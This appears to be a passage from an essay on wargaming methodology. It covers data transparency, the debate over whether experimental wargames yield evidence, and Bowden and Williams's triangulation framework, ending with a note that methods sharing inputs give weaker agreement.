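Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College told the Atlantic Council that releasing all the data would help if other practitioners could review them, but she saw little hope of this for classified games that last several days and involve more than 100 players. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready*, an article by the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Pentagon does not systematically study what its wargames achieve. ARI has a reason to emphasise the shortcomings because it wants the Pentagon to create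 a new wargaming office, but its proposal for standard reports on every game would be useful even without the office.

An independent board with security clearances could check a secret game, although people with the right clearances and expertise often work for the organisations that run or sponsor such games. Games can also avoid secrecy by using fictional data. SIGNAL is set in invented countries and its full rules are published, so anyone can repeat it. Because DASH-3 used unclassified data, the Air Force could presumably have released every tool's score.

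### The dispute over what wargames can show

Wargamers disagree about whether better methods can turn a game into scientific evidence. Kollars told the Atlantic Council that the greatest misconception about wargames is that their outcomes can "prove" anything. She says they reveal gaps in people's thinking, which other methods should then investigate. Compton and colleagues say that people who seek quantitative rigour in a wargame misunderstand the method. They compare seeking such rigour to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis.

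*Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?* (2024), which has not been peer reviewed, describes wargames as thought experiments in which players build a mental picture of the conflict and make decisions based on it. On this account, success doesn't show that a decision was valid, because success depends partly on dice. Consistency doesn't show this either, because the same player may think differently next time, and two players may make the same decision for different reasons. Validity depends on how players reasoned, which their decisions indicate only loosely.

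In 2018, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues published *Next-generation wargames* in *Science*. It set out an experimental approach in which researchers assign players at random to different versions of a game, repeat the game many times and compare the results. Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues criticised the approach in a March 2019 letter, *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, and Reddie's team responded. Supporters of experimental games argue that researchers have few alternatives for some questions, because there are no past wars with today's cyber weapons to study, surveys don't immerse people in a problem, and mathematical models often assume that everyone is rational.

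Experimental games predate the debate about them. Schechter and colleagues cite examples from 1963 and 1977, and they treat "experimental" as a matter of degree. One researcher may hold everything constant except a single factor, while another may keep the scenario the same but let the players and locations vary.

People reason differently each time they play, but researchers can still test what affects their decisions by comparing many groups. Medical researchers do the same because patients respond differently to the same drug. If 50 groups of players with a cyber weapon choose to escalate much more often than 50 without it, the weapon probably affected their decisions, even if no two groups reasoned alike. The researchers would still need interviews or recordings to find out why.

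The critics have a stronger case against single games. A staff that loses the port in one game can't conclude that it would probably lose it in a war. But even one game can disprove a claim that something is impossible. If planners say no enemy could get past the four batteries, and the opposing players find a route past them under realistic rules, the planners have learned something without any statistics. Van Riper's success in Millennium Challenge was this kind of result.

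Supporters are not entirely consistent about prediction either. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend wargames for explaining why outcomes occur but warn against using them to predict. Tecott finds this puzzling because, if repeated games show that a factor makes escalation more likely, researchers should also expect more escalation in real crises where that factor is present. She thinks a well-designed series of games could justify changing a probability estimate, though no game could predict how a particular war would go.

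Tecott seems right about this, as long as the new estimate stays modest. Random assignment supports the claim that the cyber weapon changed what these players did in this game. Extending that claim to a president in a crisis requires a further argument about how similar the people and situations are. Repeating the game with officials from several countries, or with a different crisis, would strengthen that argument, but adding more players of the same kind would not.

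Researchers can also use the two approaches in sequence. An open game with a few experts might reveal that crews stop questioning the prediction function once it has been right several times in a row, which nobody would have thought to test in advance. A controlled experiment with 52 crews could then measure how large the effect is.

### Agreement across methods

Bowden and Williams turn this sequence into a framework for the Australian Army. They order methods from the most controlled to the most realistic, with mathematical models instead of laboratory experiments at the controlled end and real operations at the other. A study usually starts near the realistic end to find out what matters, moves towards simpler models to isolate causes, and finally returns to experts or real events to check that the answer still makes sense.

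They also use five kinds of triangulation to assess how completely a study has covered its subject. The table gives examples of these for the port.

| Kind | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The people and sources that provide information | Missile crews, pilots and port staff |
| Investigator | The analysts, all from the same field | Two analysts score the same recordings separately |
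| Theory | The fields the analysts come from | A psychologist and a radar engineer interpret the same mistake |
| Method | The technique | A wargame, a simulator trial and a live exercise |
| Environment | The setting | A port, a desert airfield and a mountain pass |

One study looked at how the Australian Army could use fewer calibres of mortar and artillery without losing too much firepower. Over about a year, analysts compared ten combinations using discussions, wargames, simulation and mathematical models. The results changed several of the country's planned defence purchases. But the study used only one brigade's plan on one kind of terrain, which Bowden and Williams count among its main weaknesses. A second study tested a way of using firepower to find enemy forces. Its wargame covered three types of terrain, but there were only enough resources to include the most dangerous one in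 the later stages.

The framework makes such gaps visible, unlike a report that simply calls an exercise realistic. It does not specify how many kinds of triangulation are enough, a question Bowden and Williams leave for future work. They use triangulation to make sure they have not missed an important perspective, rather than to confirm a result. The difference matters because it is easy to mistake agreement between several methods for proof.

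Agreement between a wargame, a simulation and a mathematical model is weaker evidence when they share inputs. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the prediction function, all three will do so 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But all three may take the missile's hit rate from the same table. If that table has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and an error in it would make all three wrongly favour the function, they will agree on the wrong answer at least 20 per cent of the time. Methods that feed their results into one another, as in the Australian studies, are even less independent. Before counting agreement as evidence, analysts should list the inputs the methods share and check whether the conclusion holds when those inputs change.
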